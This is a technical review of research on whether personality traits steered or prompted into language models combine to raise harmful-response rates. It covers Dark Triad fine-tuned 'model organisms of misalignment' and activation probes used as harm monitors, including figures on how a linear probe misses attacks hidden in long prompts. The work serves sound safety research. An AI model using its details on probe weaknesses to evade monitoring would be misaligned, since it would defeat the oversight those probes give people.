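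Many combinations of language and brevity vectors worked, producing, for example, short German answers to English questions. But their average results were generally worse than those from asking for a brief answer in the target language, and success varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B worst. Kang and colleagues attribute the variation to a slight overlap between the two vectors. That explanation is doubtful, because the overlap appears at late layers and they added the vectors at early and middle layers. They conclude that plain addition can work with the right layers and strengths, which is reasonable, although it seems to work only some of the time for language and brevity.

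Their outcome measure would be a poor choice for testing an interaction. It is the harmonic mean of success at switching language, success at shortening the answer, and relevance, and it is zero if any of these is zero. Suppose each vector fully achieves its own goal, doesn't affect the other, and leaves the answers relevant. The harmonic mean would be 0 with neither vector or only one, and 1 with both, so the interaction contrast would be 1 even though the two effects are independent. Any score that gives extra credit for showing both traits at once has this problem, so the traits need separate scores.

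### Interference between traits and interactions in harm

All these experiments test whether traits interfere with each other's expression. The claim about misconduct is that harm depends on a combination of traits. Traits can interfere with each other without harm depending on their combination, and vice versa.

Suppose a carelessness vector raises carelessness from 0 to 80, a callousness vector does the same for callousness, and applying both raises each trait only to 50. Suppose also that each point of either trait adds 0.2 percentage points to the harmful-response rate, whatever the level of the other trait. The rate is then 0% with neither vector, 16% with either one and 20% with both. The contrast is −12 percentage points, even though the traits do not interact in causing harm. An experimenter who recorded only the doses and the harm rate would report an interaction, but it would come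 entirely from the vectors raising each trait less when applied together.

Clean composition, as with the inventive and nervous vectors, is also no evidence that harm is additive. Even if both traits reached 80 when steered together, with no interference, the model might still cause harm only when both were high. A good test of harm does need clean composition, because it lets the experimenter produce the four trait combinations as intended.

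When two traits weaken each other, the experimenter can increase the steering strengths used for the pair until each trait scores as high as it did alone, then check that coherence has not dropped. If no strengths achieve this, the model never reaches the combination that the hypothesis is about, so a low harm rate is only weak evidence about how harmful that combination would be.

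## Testing harmful outputs for trait interactions

The most useful published data on traits and harmful outputs come from *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports language models' harmful-response rates under 25 personas built from the Big Five. The personas include every trait at a high and a low level, several combinations, and a neutral persona. For three of the combinations, the data cover all four cells of a two-by-two design. *Persona Non Grata* states that the combinations are included to capture interaction effects, but it does not calculate an interaction contrast. All contrasts, additive predictions and vector lengths below are this report's own calculations from published figures.

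Li and colleagues tested four standard models, applying each persona with either a system prompt or added steering vectors. They gave the models about 380 harmful requests per persona in eight areas, including cybersecurity, medicine and violence. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, labelled the answers. Its labels matched the majority of three automated judges on 90.5% of a sample of 1,500 answers.

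### Prompted pairs do less harm than the sum

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful-response rate was .033 with the neutral prompt, .414 with low conscientiousness and .113 with low agreeableness. If the two effects added, a persona low on both would have a rate of .494. Its actual rate was .197, so the contrast is −.297, or −2.4 in log-odds. The sign is the same in the other three models:

| Model | Neutral | Low conscientiousness | Low agreeableness | Both | Contrast (calculated) | In log-odds (calculated) |
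|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .033 | .414 | .113 | .197 | −.297 | −2.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | .107 | .420 | .208 | .420 | −.101 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | .028 | .352 | .405 | .408 | −.321 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | .043 | .470 | .478 | .465 | −.440 | −3.0 |

In Llama, low agreeableness raises the rate by 8 percentage points when conscientiousness is average but lowers it by 22 points when conscientiousness is low. At face value, this is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale could remove.

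Low conscientiousness with high neuroticism gives a similar result. The calculated contrasts run from −.170 in Gemma to −.392 in Qwen3.5-27B, and from −1.1 to −2.8 in log-odds. In these data, two bad traits don't amplify each other's effects and, if anything, weaken them.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain most of this. With 380 independent requests per cell, the standard error of each contrast would be about .04, so only Gemma's −.101 is in much doubt. The three repeat runs barely reduce this error, because the models ran at temperature 0 and gave nearly the same answers each time.

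Li and colleagues also ran a version that added five sample in-character dialogues after the description. The contrast for low conscientiousness and low agreeableness was again negative in Llama and both Qwen models (−.113, −.175 and −.358). In Gemma it was +.014, but all four rates were .022 or lower, so there was very little to analyse.

### How much the wording of the prompts could explain

The two-trait prompts probably describe each trait more weakly than the single-trait prompts. The printed prompt for low conscientiousness uses six adjectives: careless, disorganized, inefficient, negligent, impulsive and sloppy. The printed two-trait prompt, for high conscientiousness and high agreeableness, uses three per trait. The printed narcissism prompt also uses three per trait, and keeps only "careless", "disorganized" and "inefficient" for low conscientiousness. If the other combinations follow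 the same template, those with low conscientiousness omit "negligent" and "impulsive", which seem at least as relevant to safety as "disorganized".

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $s$, $a$ and $b$ be the log-odds of a harmful answer with the neutral prompt and with each single trait. Suppose that half the adjectives have half the effect, and that the traits don't interact. The log-odds for the pair are then

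$$s+\tfrac12(a-s)+\tfrac12(b-s)=\tfrac12(a+b),$$

which is midway between the two single traits, whatever the baseline. This prediction comes close to the observed rates:

| Model | Low conscientiousness + low agreeableness: predicted | Observed | Low conscientiousness + high neuroticism: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .231 | .197 | .362 | .392 |
| Gemma-3-27B | .304 | .420 | .317 | .373 |
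| Qwen3.5-9B | .378 | .408 | .335 | .340 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | .474 | .465 | .402 | .373 |

Seven of the eight predictions are within 6 points of the measured values. The exception is a pair in Gemma that did more harm than predicted. Halving the adjectives would therefore be enough to produce the apparent interaction, including the crossover in Llama. But three adjectives might convey a trait almost as well as six, in which case most of the interaction is real. The published prompts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

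The neutral prompt is also worded differently from the others. It begins "You are a helpful AI assistant", while the printed single-trait and two-trait prompts begin "You are a person who is". If playing a person raises the rate by $p$ whatever the traits, $p$ appears in three of the four cells and shifts the contrast by $p-p-p=-p$. This effect is probably small, because in every model the safest non-neutral persona had a rate no more than .022 above neutral.

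A ceiling on the rates may matter more, since no prompted persona exceeded .42 in Llama or Qwen3.5-9B, or .54 in the other two models. In both Qwen models, low conscientiousness and low agreeableness each brought the rate close to the maximum on its own. Perhaps these models refuse about half the requests under any persona. Using log-odds would not correct for that, because the log-odds scale puts the ceiling at 100%.

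Finally, each persona has only one prompt. The personas for Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation) and narcissism have identical Big Five profiles but different wording. Their rates differ by .04 to .12, depending on the model, so wording alone can produce a difference as large as Gemma's contrast.

A fairer experiment would use the same number of adjectives for a trait whether or not another trait is present, and pad the single-trait prompts with neutral adjectives so that all prompts are the same length. It would also describe the neutral persona as a person.

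### The "prosocial persona paradox"

Li and colleagues built one steering vector per trait from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences, scaled it to length 1, and added it at eight layers with a coefficient of 1. For a low trait, they reversed the vector's sign, and for a combination of traits, they summed the vectors, so this is additive steering as defined earlier.

The paper's best-known result concerns a persona that combines high conscientiousness with high agreeableness. This persona was among the safest in Llama when prompted, with a rate of .037, but had the highest rate of any persona, .818, when produced by adding steering vectors. Li and colleagues call this the prosocial persona paradox, and it looks like evidence that a combination of harmless traits is dangerous.

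However, high conscientiousness alone had a steered rate of .772 and high agreeableness alone .723. The neutral persona's rate in the steering test was .038. By the paper's formula a neutral profile adds no vector, so this should be close to the unsteered rate. The calculated contrast is

$$.818-.772-.723+.038=-.639.$$

Additive effects would require a rate of 1.457, but a rate cannot exceed 1, so even a model that answered every request harmfully would have had a contrast of −.457. The pair's rate is less than 5 percentage points above the rate for high conscientiousness alone. The paradox therefore mostly reflects two main effects that are already close to the ceiling. The persona's first-place ranking is also uncertain, because its rate is .810 in the paper's breakdown by area, the same as the overall rate for high openness alone.

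Steering Llama towards low conscientiousness also raised the rate of harmful outputs, from .038 to .295, and steering it towards low agreeableness raised it to .453. Both directions of all five traits raised the rate. A single trait could be dangerous at both extremes, but it would be odd if all five were. Each main effect can be split into a part that is the same in both directions and a part that reverses. The shared part is +.50 for conscientiousness and +.55 for agreeableness, and the parts that reverse are ±.24 and ±.14. Most of the extra harm therefore comes from steering the model at all, not from steering it towards a prosocial trait.

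Li and colleagues explain the paradox with the refusal direction, a direction in activation space linked to refusing requests. The conscientiousness vector points away from it the most (average cosine −.16), and only the neuroticism vector points towards it (+.08). This account correctly predicts which end of the scale is more dangerous for four of the five traits. It also implies that steering towards low conscientiousness should make Llama safer, but doing so raised the rate more than sevenfold.

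They ruled out some simpler explanations. The reversal between prompting and steering appeared at all five coefficients tested, from 0.25 to 2. At a coefficient of 1, steered outputs were coherent on inspection, though one answer described plagiarism as "a vital aspect of academic and professional work". These checks support the claim that a safe prompt doesn't guarantee safe steering, but they don't test whether the two traits interact. That would require the rate for each trait alone at a coefficient well below the ceiling, and the test of weaker coefficients included the pair but neither trait alone.

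The paper reports that the paradox replicated in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At a coefficient of 4, the rate was .600 for the prosocial pair and .288 for the neutral persona. The ten personas in that test did not include high conscientiousness alone, so we can't tell from this result what the combination adds.

### Steered pairs that do more harm than the sum

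In Qwen3.5-9B, steering produced the pattern that the interaction hypothesis predicts. The rate was .075 with low conscientiousness, .050 with low agreeableness, and .250 with both. One trait pair in Llama shows the same pattern. The table shows the three complete designs in both models. For the missing unsteered cell, the calculations use .038 in Llama. The paper reports no unsteered rate for Qwen, so the calculations use the neutral *prompt's* rate of .028 as a stand-in.

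| Model | Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Contrast (calculated) | In log-odds (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | High conscientiousness, high agreeableness | .772 | .723 | .818 | −.639 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low conscientiousness, low agreeableness | .295 | .453 | .730 | +.020 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | .295 | .087 | .738 | +.394 | +1.0 |
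| Qwen3.5-9B | High conscientiousness, high agreeableness | .035 | .080 | .235 | +.148 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Low conscientiousness, low agreeableness | .075 | .050 | .250 | +.153 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | .075 | .028 | .130 | +.055 | +0.6 |

In the first two Qwen pairs, the stand-in for the unsteered rate has little effect on the probability contrasts, which would be at least +.12 even if the unsteered model never answered harmfully. But both log-odds contrasts would disappear if the true unsteered rate were about 1%.

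The Qwen results are weak evidence that carelessness and callousness reinforce each other, because steering in the exact opposite direction had almost the same effect. One pair adds the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors and the other subtracts both, and the rates were .235 and .250. Each pair also moved the activations 1.82 times as far as a single vector, based on the published cosine of .65 between the two vectors. General damage from this larger shift could produce both results, and Li and colleagues did not test random vectors of equal length.

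The direction of the combined push evidently matters a great deal, so length can't be the whole explanation. The most dangerous steered persona in Qwen3.5-9B combines high conscientiousness, high extraversion and low agreeableness. Its rate was .445, although none of the three traits exceeded .050 alone. Because some of these vectors partly cancel, their combined push was only 1.40 times as long as a single vector. High conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism together made a much longer push, 2.26 times a single vector, but the rate was .013.

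This is the best published hint that adding vectors can create harm that none of them causes alone, but it doesn't show that the traits themselves interact. The paper reports no trait scores for these combinations in Qwen, so it is unclear whether the model with a rate of .445 was behaving like a competitive, disagreeable achiever or had lost its ability to recognise a harmful request. For the three-trait personas, the paper also reports no results for pairs of vectors, which would show which vectors are responsible.

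The refusal-direction account does not easily explain the strongest positive interaction in Llama, between low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. Both vectors point towards refusal, so adding them should make the model safer, yet the rate rose to .738. Here, too, the combined vector was 1.65 times as long as a single vector. Li and colleagues steered with each trait alone at a coefficient of 1.5, which would make a fair comparison, but they published only the average over five personas. That average rose from .548 at a coefficient of 1 to .669 at 1.5, so some of the interaction is probably due to length.

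In Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B, all steered contrasts are within .02 of zero. This is weak evidence of additivity, because steering barely changed anything. Gemma's rates stayed between .095 and .117 for every persona, compared with .107 for its neutral prompt. Li and colleagues interpret this as robust safety training, but a vector of length 1 may also be too small to have much effect in a larger model. Llama is the only model in which they checked how strongly steering expressed the traits.

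Combining low conscientiousness with high neuroticism produced much less harm than the sum of their separate effects when Llama was prompted (−.302), but much more when it was steered (+.394). Whether two traits interact in a model can therefore depend on how the experimenter induces them.

### Other studies that combine traits

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted five models with long lists of adjectives, each preceded by "extremely". They tested each Big Five trait separately and two combinations of three traits. They did not test an interaction term (a product of traits), and they list treating traits in isolation as a limitation. Because no condition combined exactly two traits, we can't calculate an interaction contrast for any pair, but we can compare a three-trait combination with the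 sum of its traits' separate effects.

The table does this for the commonsense part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No persona | Low agreeableness | Low conscientiousness | High neuroticism | All three | Sum predicts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 69.5 | 45.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 56.5 | 45.0 | 6.1 |
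| Llama-3-8B | 63.0 | 43.0 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.9 | 44.7 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 52.3 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5 | 39.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |

In all five models, the combined traits lowered the score less than the sum of their separate effects predicts, and less than low agreeableness did alone. The prediction is unrealistic for some models, since a score of 6% would require wrong answers to almost every question. But that can't explain why adding two more bad traits to low agreeableness raised the score.

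Fewer adjectives probably don't explain this, because the printed multi-trait prompts keep the full list for each trait. But a trait can still lose its effect in a longer description. Prompting for low conscientiousness alone cut GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 84.6 to 67.8. Adding low agreeableness and high neuroticism brought the score back to 84.1. GPT-4.1 apparently stopped acting carelessly, at least on this test, when the prompt included the other two traits.

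The pattern was different for sycophancy, which Fitz and colleagues tested by challenging the models' answers and recording how often they changed them. With the same three-trait persona, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 81.9% of the time, fairly close to the calculated sum of 88.3%. DeepSeek-V3 was within 2 points of its sum, but the three Llama models exceeded theirs by 47 to 77 points. Low agreeableness made all five models less likely to change their answers, while another of the traits had the opposite effect in most of them. A trait can therefore worsen one kind of failure and reduce another, much as different kinds of human misconduct are associated with different combinations of traits.

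In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven base models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the Dark Triad traits, which are Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. For each trait, they trained a version of each model to give the most extreme answers to questionnaires designed for people. The smallest training set had only 36 items. They also trained a version of each model on all three sets together, about 140 items.

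The effects went well beyond questionnaires. On moral dilemmas where the harmful act has no good justification, the models endorsed harm this often on average:

- no fine-tuning: 22.3%
- narcissism: 40.3%
- psychopathy: 50.2%
- Machiavellianism: 54.0%
- all three: 44.3%

The combined model's harm rate was far below the calculated sum for all three traits, 99.9%, and lower than the Machiavellian model's. The combined model averaged 1.44 lies for personal gain in three opportunities, within the single-trait models' range of 1.43 to 1.62.

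Lulla and colleagues did not test interactions between traits, and their fine-tuned models are poorly suited to such a test. Fine-tuning for one trait raised the other two, and the Machiavellian models scored higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic models did (3.86 against 3.58 out of 5). Adding the three effects together therefore counts nearly the same change three times. The combined models scored only slightly higher on narcissism than the narcissistic models did (3.76 against 3.69), and lower than the Machiavellian models on the other two traits, so there is little reason to expect more harm from them. The paper's study of 318 people didn't test interactions either, because it used each behaviour as a separate predictor of a person's dark traits.

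*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* comes closest in wording to the claim that failures arise from combinations of traits. For example, it proposes that one kind of sycophancy is flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness. This is a weighted sum of three vectors, with no product term to represent an interaction. If this decomposition worked, it would show that sycophancy has a trait profile, which linear steering can capture.

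The results so far are cosine similarities in four small models. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the sycophancy vector was closest to extraversion, with some similarity to honesty-humility and little to conscientiousness. These similarities are not evidence for or against an interaction.

### Whether measured traits predict conduct

All these comparisons depend on the model having the traits it is labelled with. Researchers usually check this with a questionnaire because it takes only seconds, but the answers are a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

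Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models two standard questionnaires covering the Big Five and self-regulation. They then tested the models on tasks adapted from psychology: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of implicit social bias, questions that compare confidence with accuracy, and dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. For the largest Qwen model, the figure was 82%.

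Han and colleagues found that prompting for an agreeable persona greatly increased self-rated agreeableness (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = .67). This seems to contradict Fitz and colleagues, who changed behaviour substantially with prompts. The difference may be partly because Han and colleagues raised agreeableness, which is already high in most instruction-tuned models. Fitz and colleagues found that raising it had small and inconsistent effects on how often models gave way, while lowering it had large effects, cutting the rate in Llama-3-70B from 79.2% to 6.4%. So a persona prompt can change behaviour, but its effect on questionnaire answers doesn't show whether it has.

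GPT-4.1's self-rated conscientiousness was 1.10 out of 5 with the low-conscientiousness prompt and 1.17 with a prompt for low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high extraversion. Its MMLU scores under the two prompts were 67.8 and 83.7, respectively. An experimenter who relied on the questionnaire would conclude that low conscientiousness was equally strong in both conditions, and might then mistake its weaker effect on behaviour under the combined prompt for a trait interaction.

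*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) infers traits from what AI agents do rather than from questionnaires. The team collected 345,667 records of agents working on tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue, and analysed a sample of 27,803 records from 80 models. A language model labelled each step with a type of action, and a dictionary-based program counted words by category. From 318 candidate features, the team kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks, and different between models.

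These features reduced to six traits: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Their correlations with self-reported Big Five scores averaged only .11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Extraversion, for example, correlated at .07 with being energetic (p = .58). Those two figures imply a sample of about 65 models, and in a sample that small, unrelated scores would produce correlations averaging about .10 in absolute value by chance. The questionnaire scores were therefore almost useless for predicting these working habits.

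The six traits describe working style, and Zhao and colleagues did not set out to predict harmful answers with them. The correlations also compare different models, whereas a steering experiment compares one model with itself. A vector could raise both a model's questionnaire score and the matching behaviour even if scores don't predict behaviour across models. But an experimenter has to demonstrate this, especially the change in behaviour.

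Judge ratings of ordinary answers are a reasonable compromise. Li and colleagues used them to match the strength of prompting and steering in Llama. The model answered 50 everyday questions under several personas, and another model rated the answers on the Big Five from −2 to 2. A steering coefficient of 1 gave the closest overall match. For the prosocial pair, the remaining gap was .41, but this is an average over conscientiousness and agreeableness, so one trait could have been much stronger than the other without changing it.

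A test for an interaction therefore needs to rate each trait separately. Tasks with a measurable result would be better still. For carelessness, the measure could be the number of unchecked errors in a spreadsheet or skipped steps in a set of instructions. If the careless model makes as many errors when it is also made callous, then it has at least stayed careless with the two traits combined.

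## Probing activations for interactions and steering on the result

Engineers can use a probe to check a model's activations for a harmful combination of traits while the model is still writing its answer, whereas a judge can score the answer only once it is written. The probe's output can also help them decide how to steer. A linear probe's weights give one direction, which engineers can add to or subtract from the activations on every input. With a nonlinear probe, the correction may vary with the activations.

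### From a linear probe to a full quadratic one

Suppose a team sets carelessness and callousness in all four combinations, records an activation $h$ of width 4,096 for each answer, and labels the answer harmful or harmless. It could fit any of these probes, each of which estimates the log-odds of harm:

| Probe | Score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $b+w^\top h$ | 4,097 |
| Two trait scores and their product | $b_0+b_1s_1+b_2s_2+b_3s_1s_2$ | 4 |
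| Low-rank quadratic | linear score $+\sum_{r=1}^{R}(p_r^\top h)(q_r^\top h)$ | 4,097, plus 8,192 per product |
| Full quadratic | linear score $+\,h^\top Wh$ | 4,097, plus 8,390,656 |

In the second probe, $s_1=v_1^\top h$ and $s_2=v_2^\top h$ measure how far the activation lies along each trait's direction. The team learns those directions from separate data, so the probe has only four numbers to fit. This is moderated regression applied to activations. The low-rank probe also multiplies projections onto pairs of directions, but its directions come from the harm labels. The full quadratic probe has a weight for every pair of coordinates, including each coordinate with itself, for a total of $4{,}096\times4{,}097/2$, or about 8.4 million. A neural probe with one hidden layer of 256 units has about a million parameters, which puts it between the low-rank and full quadratic probes in size.

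A linear probe of this width can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 activations if the activations are affinely independent. For the full quadratic probe, the limit is about 8.4 million. A dataset of 5,000 labelled answers is plenty for the four-parameter probe and barely enough for the linear one, but the full quadratic probe has almost 1,700 parameters per answer. The bigger probes can still be trained by penalising large weights, but the result then depends heavily on the penalty.

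*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a principled reason to extend a linear probe with products rather than another nonlinear function. Two models can behave identically although their final-layer activations use different coordinates. Lee and Kondor therefore require that a change of coordinates not affect what a family of probes can read. They also require that each probe be a weighted sum with a limited number of free weights. Only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. Linear probes are the degree-one case, and quadratic probes, which add the products, are the degree-two case. A limit on the number of products $R$ also holds after a change of coordinates, but a limit on the number of neuron pairs does not.

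### Measuring the gain over a linear probe

The useful result is how much better a probe with products does than a linear one on data that neither has seen. A fair comparison goes like this:

1. Divide the data by harmful request and by the wording of the trait prompts, so that the test set contains new requests and new wordings. Set some trait pairs aside completely.
2. Fit the linear probe, choosing its layer and penalty on validation data.
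3. Add the products and fit again, with the same search over layers, penalties and random seeds.
4. Compare the two on the test set, and resample whole requests to get a confidence interval for the gain.

With ten traits, the team might train on 36 of the 45 pairs and test on the other nine, making sure that every trait also appears in the training pairs. The four-parameter probe can't be tested this way because its $b_3$ is specific to one pair, but a low-rank probe can. A gain on the new pairs would suggest that harmful combinations have something in common. If the gain appears only on the training pairs, the traits in those pairs may still interact, but the probe won't help find other dangerous pairs.

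The choice of metric affects which interactions the team can find. A linear probe with a threshold can classify an AND perfectly, so adding an interaction term may not improve accuracy even when harm occurs only with both traits. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, detects interactions that remain in log-odds. The team should also add the squares, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, to the four-parameter probe, as in any moderated regression.

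A gain from a larger quadratic probe could come from anything in the activations, including the topic of the request. To find the part that concerns two particular traits, take the probe's score in the four steered states and compute the interaction contrast. If $W$ is symmetric, this is

$$2ab\,v_1^\top Wv_2$$

for doses $a$ and $b$. It has the same form as the curvature term for additive steering, but it describes the probe's score and not the model's behaviour. If it is close to zero, the gain has little to do with that pair.

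### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by learning the answers itself. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe might learn that "walk" is a verb by memorising the word, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. It gives each distinct word a random tag, which the model cannot have learned, and uses that tag wherever the word appears. They then trained the same kind of probe on these tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

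For trait combinations, the wording of the system prompt takes the place of the word. If the team uses only one prompt for each of the four combinations, the four average activations will almost never lie exactly in one plane, so a linear probe can divide them in any way. It could therefore learn random labels for the four prompts about as well as the real ones. To avoid this, the team needs dozens of wordings per combination. It can then give each wording a random label, measure how much adding products improves the probe on this control task, and subtract that from the improvement on the real task.

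*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that would suit a study of trait interactions. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task directly. Position in the reasoning is a confounder because earlier states help more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, with an average AUROC margin of .284 for Llama 3.1 8B and .263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Shuffling harm labels within each trait combination would similarly show whether a probe distinguishes harmful from harmless answers or only identifies the combination.

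Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for Hewitt and Liang's control would simply memorise, which makes the control unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. Testing probes on new wordings and new trait pairs is a better safeguard, because memorised labels don't help with them.

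### How much nonlinear probes gain on harmful requests

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, ran the closest published equivalent of this comparison. They start with an ordinary linear probe on the activation $z$, averaged over the tokens of a prompt. They then freeze it and train a second-order term, freeze that and train a third-order term, and so on up to the fifth order. The term of order $k$ is

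$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r\,(u_r^\top z)^k.$$

Most of the experiments use $R=64$. With $R=1$, the second-order term is the square of a single direction, so it can represent a curve in one trait but not the product of two. A product takes two squares:

$$s_1s_2=\tfrac14\left[(s_1+s_2)^2-(s_1-s_2)^2\right].$$

Oldfield and colleagues found that $R=1$ often failed to improve reliably on a linear probe, and suggest at least 32.

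The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, which contains 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many written to slip past safety measures. The table gives F1 scores on the test set. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of prompts it flags that are harmful, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Fifth-order polynomial | Gain over linear |
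|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

These gains are small, and part of Llama's gain comes from the choice of layer. The table uses layer 16, the better of the two layers in the main comparison. In a wider search, both probes scored highest on the validation data at layer 12, where the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by only 0.16 points on the test data (84.78 to 84.62). Qwen's gain shrank from 1.85 points on the validation prompts to 0.04 on the test prompts, which shows why the test set has to differ from the training data.

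The polynomial did better when Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probes to other datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 real user prompts, F1 rose from 46.3 with the linear probe to 57.7 with the polynomial. The polynomial caught more of the toxic prompts (82.2% against 78.7%) and wrongly flagged fewer of the others (8.0% against 12.5%), so a different threshold can't explain the improvement. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the gain was 2.8 points. Within WildGuardMix, accuracy rose by almost 10 points for some kinds of harm, including prompts about private information and social stereotypes.

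These results don't show that traits interact. The probes classify harmful requests rather than harmful behaviour, and the products combine neurons, not traits. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the strongest pairs of neurons each added about 0.005 to a total score of 18.11. The published scores also include terms up to the fifth order, so they don't isolate pairwise products.

Larger differences between linear and nonlinear probes in other studies have other causes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Overall error, weighted mostly towards false alarms on ordinary traffic, was 6.18% for a linear probe and 2.50% for the best new design, a nonlinear probe that picks out the most suspicious passage. But the linear probe averaged its score over the whole prompt, and it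 missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The gap was much smaller on short attacks, where the linear probe missed 13.7% and the nonlinear probe missed 8.1%.

Kramár and colleagues also kept the linear scores for each token but replaced their average with the peak of a moving average. This cut the share of long attacks that the probe missed to 1.7%, but raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. The way a probe combines tokens can therefore matter more than whether it multiplies activations. They also trained each probe from 100 random seeds and kept the best on validation data. Nonlinear probes vary more between seeds, so trying many seeds for the nonlinear probe and only one for the linear probe will exaggerate the nonlinear probe's advantage.

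*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to avoid activations that a harmfulness probe flagged, using either one linear probe or a group of 16 nonlinear ones. Both approaches produced similar trade-offs between harmlessness and general ability. The experiment tested how useful the probes were as training signals, not how accurately they detected harm.

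Products help most when the label depends on whether two things match. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor found that adding a single product of two learned directions raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points in Pythia models. Agreement is essentially the opposite of XOR, so a linear probe should struggle with it unless the model has already computed the answer. Harmful requests evidently don't often pose that problem. Harmful combinations of traits might do so, but nobody seems to have tested them this way.

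### When a linear probe can read a combination

Language models may compute many combinations of features in advance. One researcher claimed that a model that linearly represents two features will often also represent their XOR. Sam Marks thought this was absurd and set out to disprove it in a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

The experiment used 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. One probe had to detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which is true when a statement has exactly one of the two. There is no obvious reason for a model to represent this, and a probe that could read only the two separate features would get at most 75% accuracy. The probe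 was nearly perfect, as were the probes for every other XOR that Marks tried. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still read the name and the negation but no longer their XOR. The XOR direction therefore seems to come from something the model learned, not merely from the large number of dimensions.

Results in the replies limit how far the finding generalises. One commenter's probes on another model exceeded 90% accuracy on each of two features of Amazon reviews, but reached no more than 75% on their XOR. Others probed the small model Pythia-70m and exceeded 75% only in its last layer, at one point in training. Some of the original probes had also scored well below 50%, which should not happen by chance in a large independent test set. Marks traced this to the train-test split, which had made the two sets depend on each other, and reran the probes on 10,000 inputs of a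 different kind.

Another reply proved that a model can't represent every XOR of many features linearly. Separating all XORs of $n$ features, including those of three or more, takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has a width of 5,120, which is enough for at most 24 features.

Several commenters tried to explain why probes can read XORs. The simplest suggestion is that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because both compete for the same attention heads. A probe can pick up the XOR from this difference even if it is small, as long as it is systematic. A simulation with random networks supported a related idea, that XORs become readable when the input contains many redundant copies of each feature. In both explanations, the XOR is a by-product that the model need not use. In Marks's data, the XOR also accounted for much less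 of the variation in the activations than the name or the negation did.

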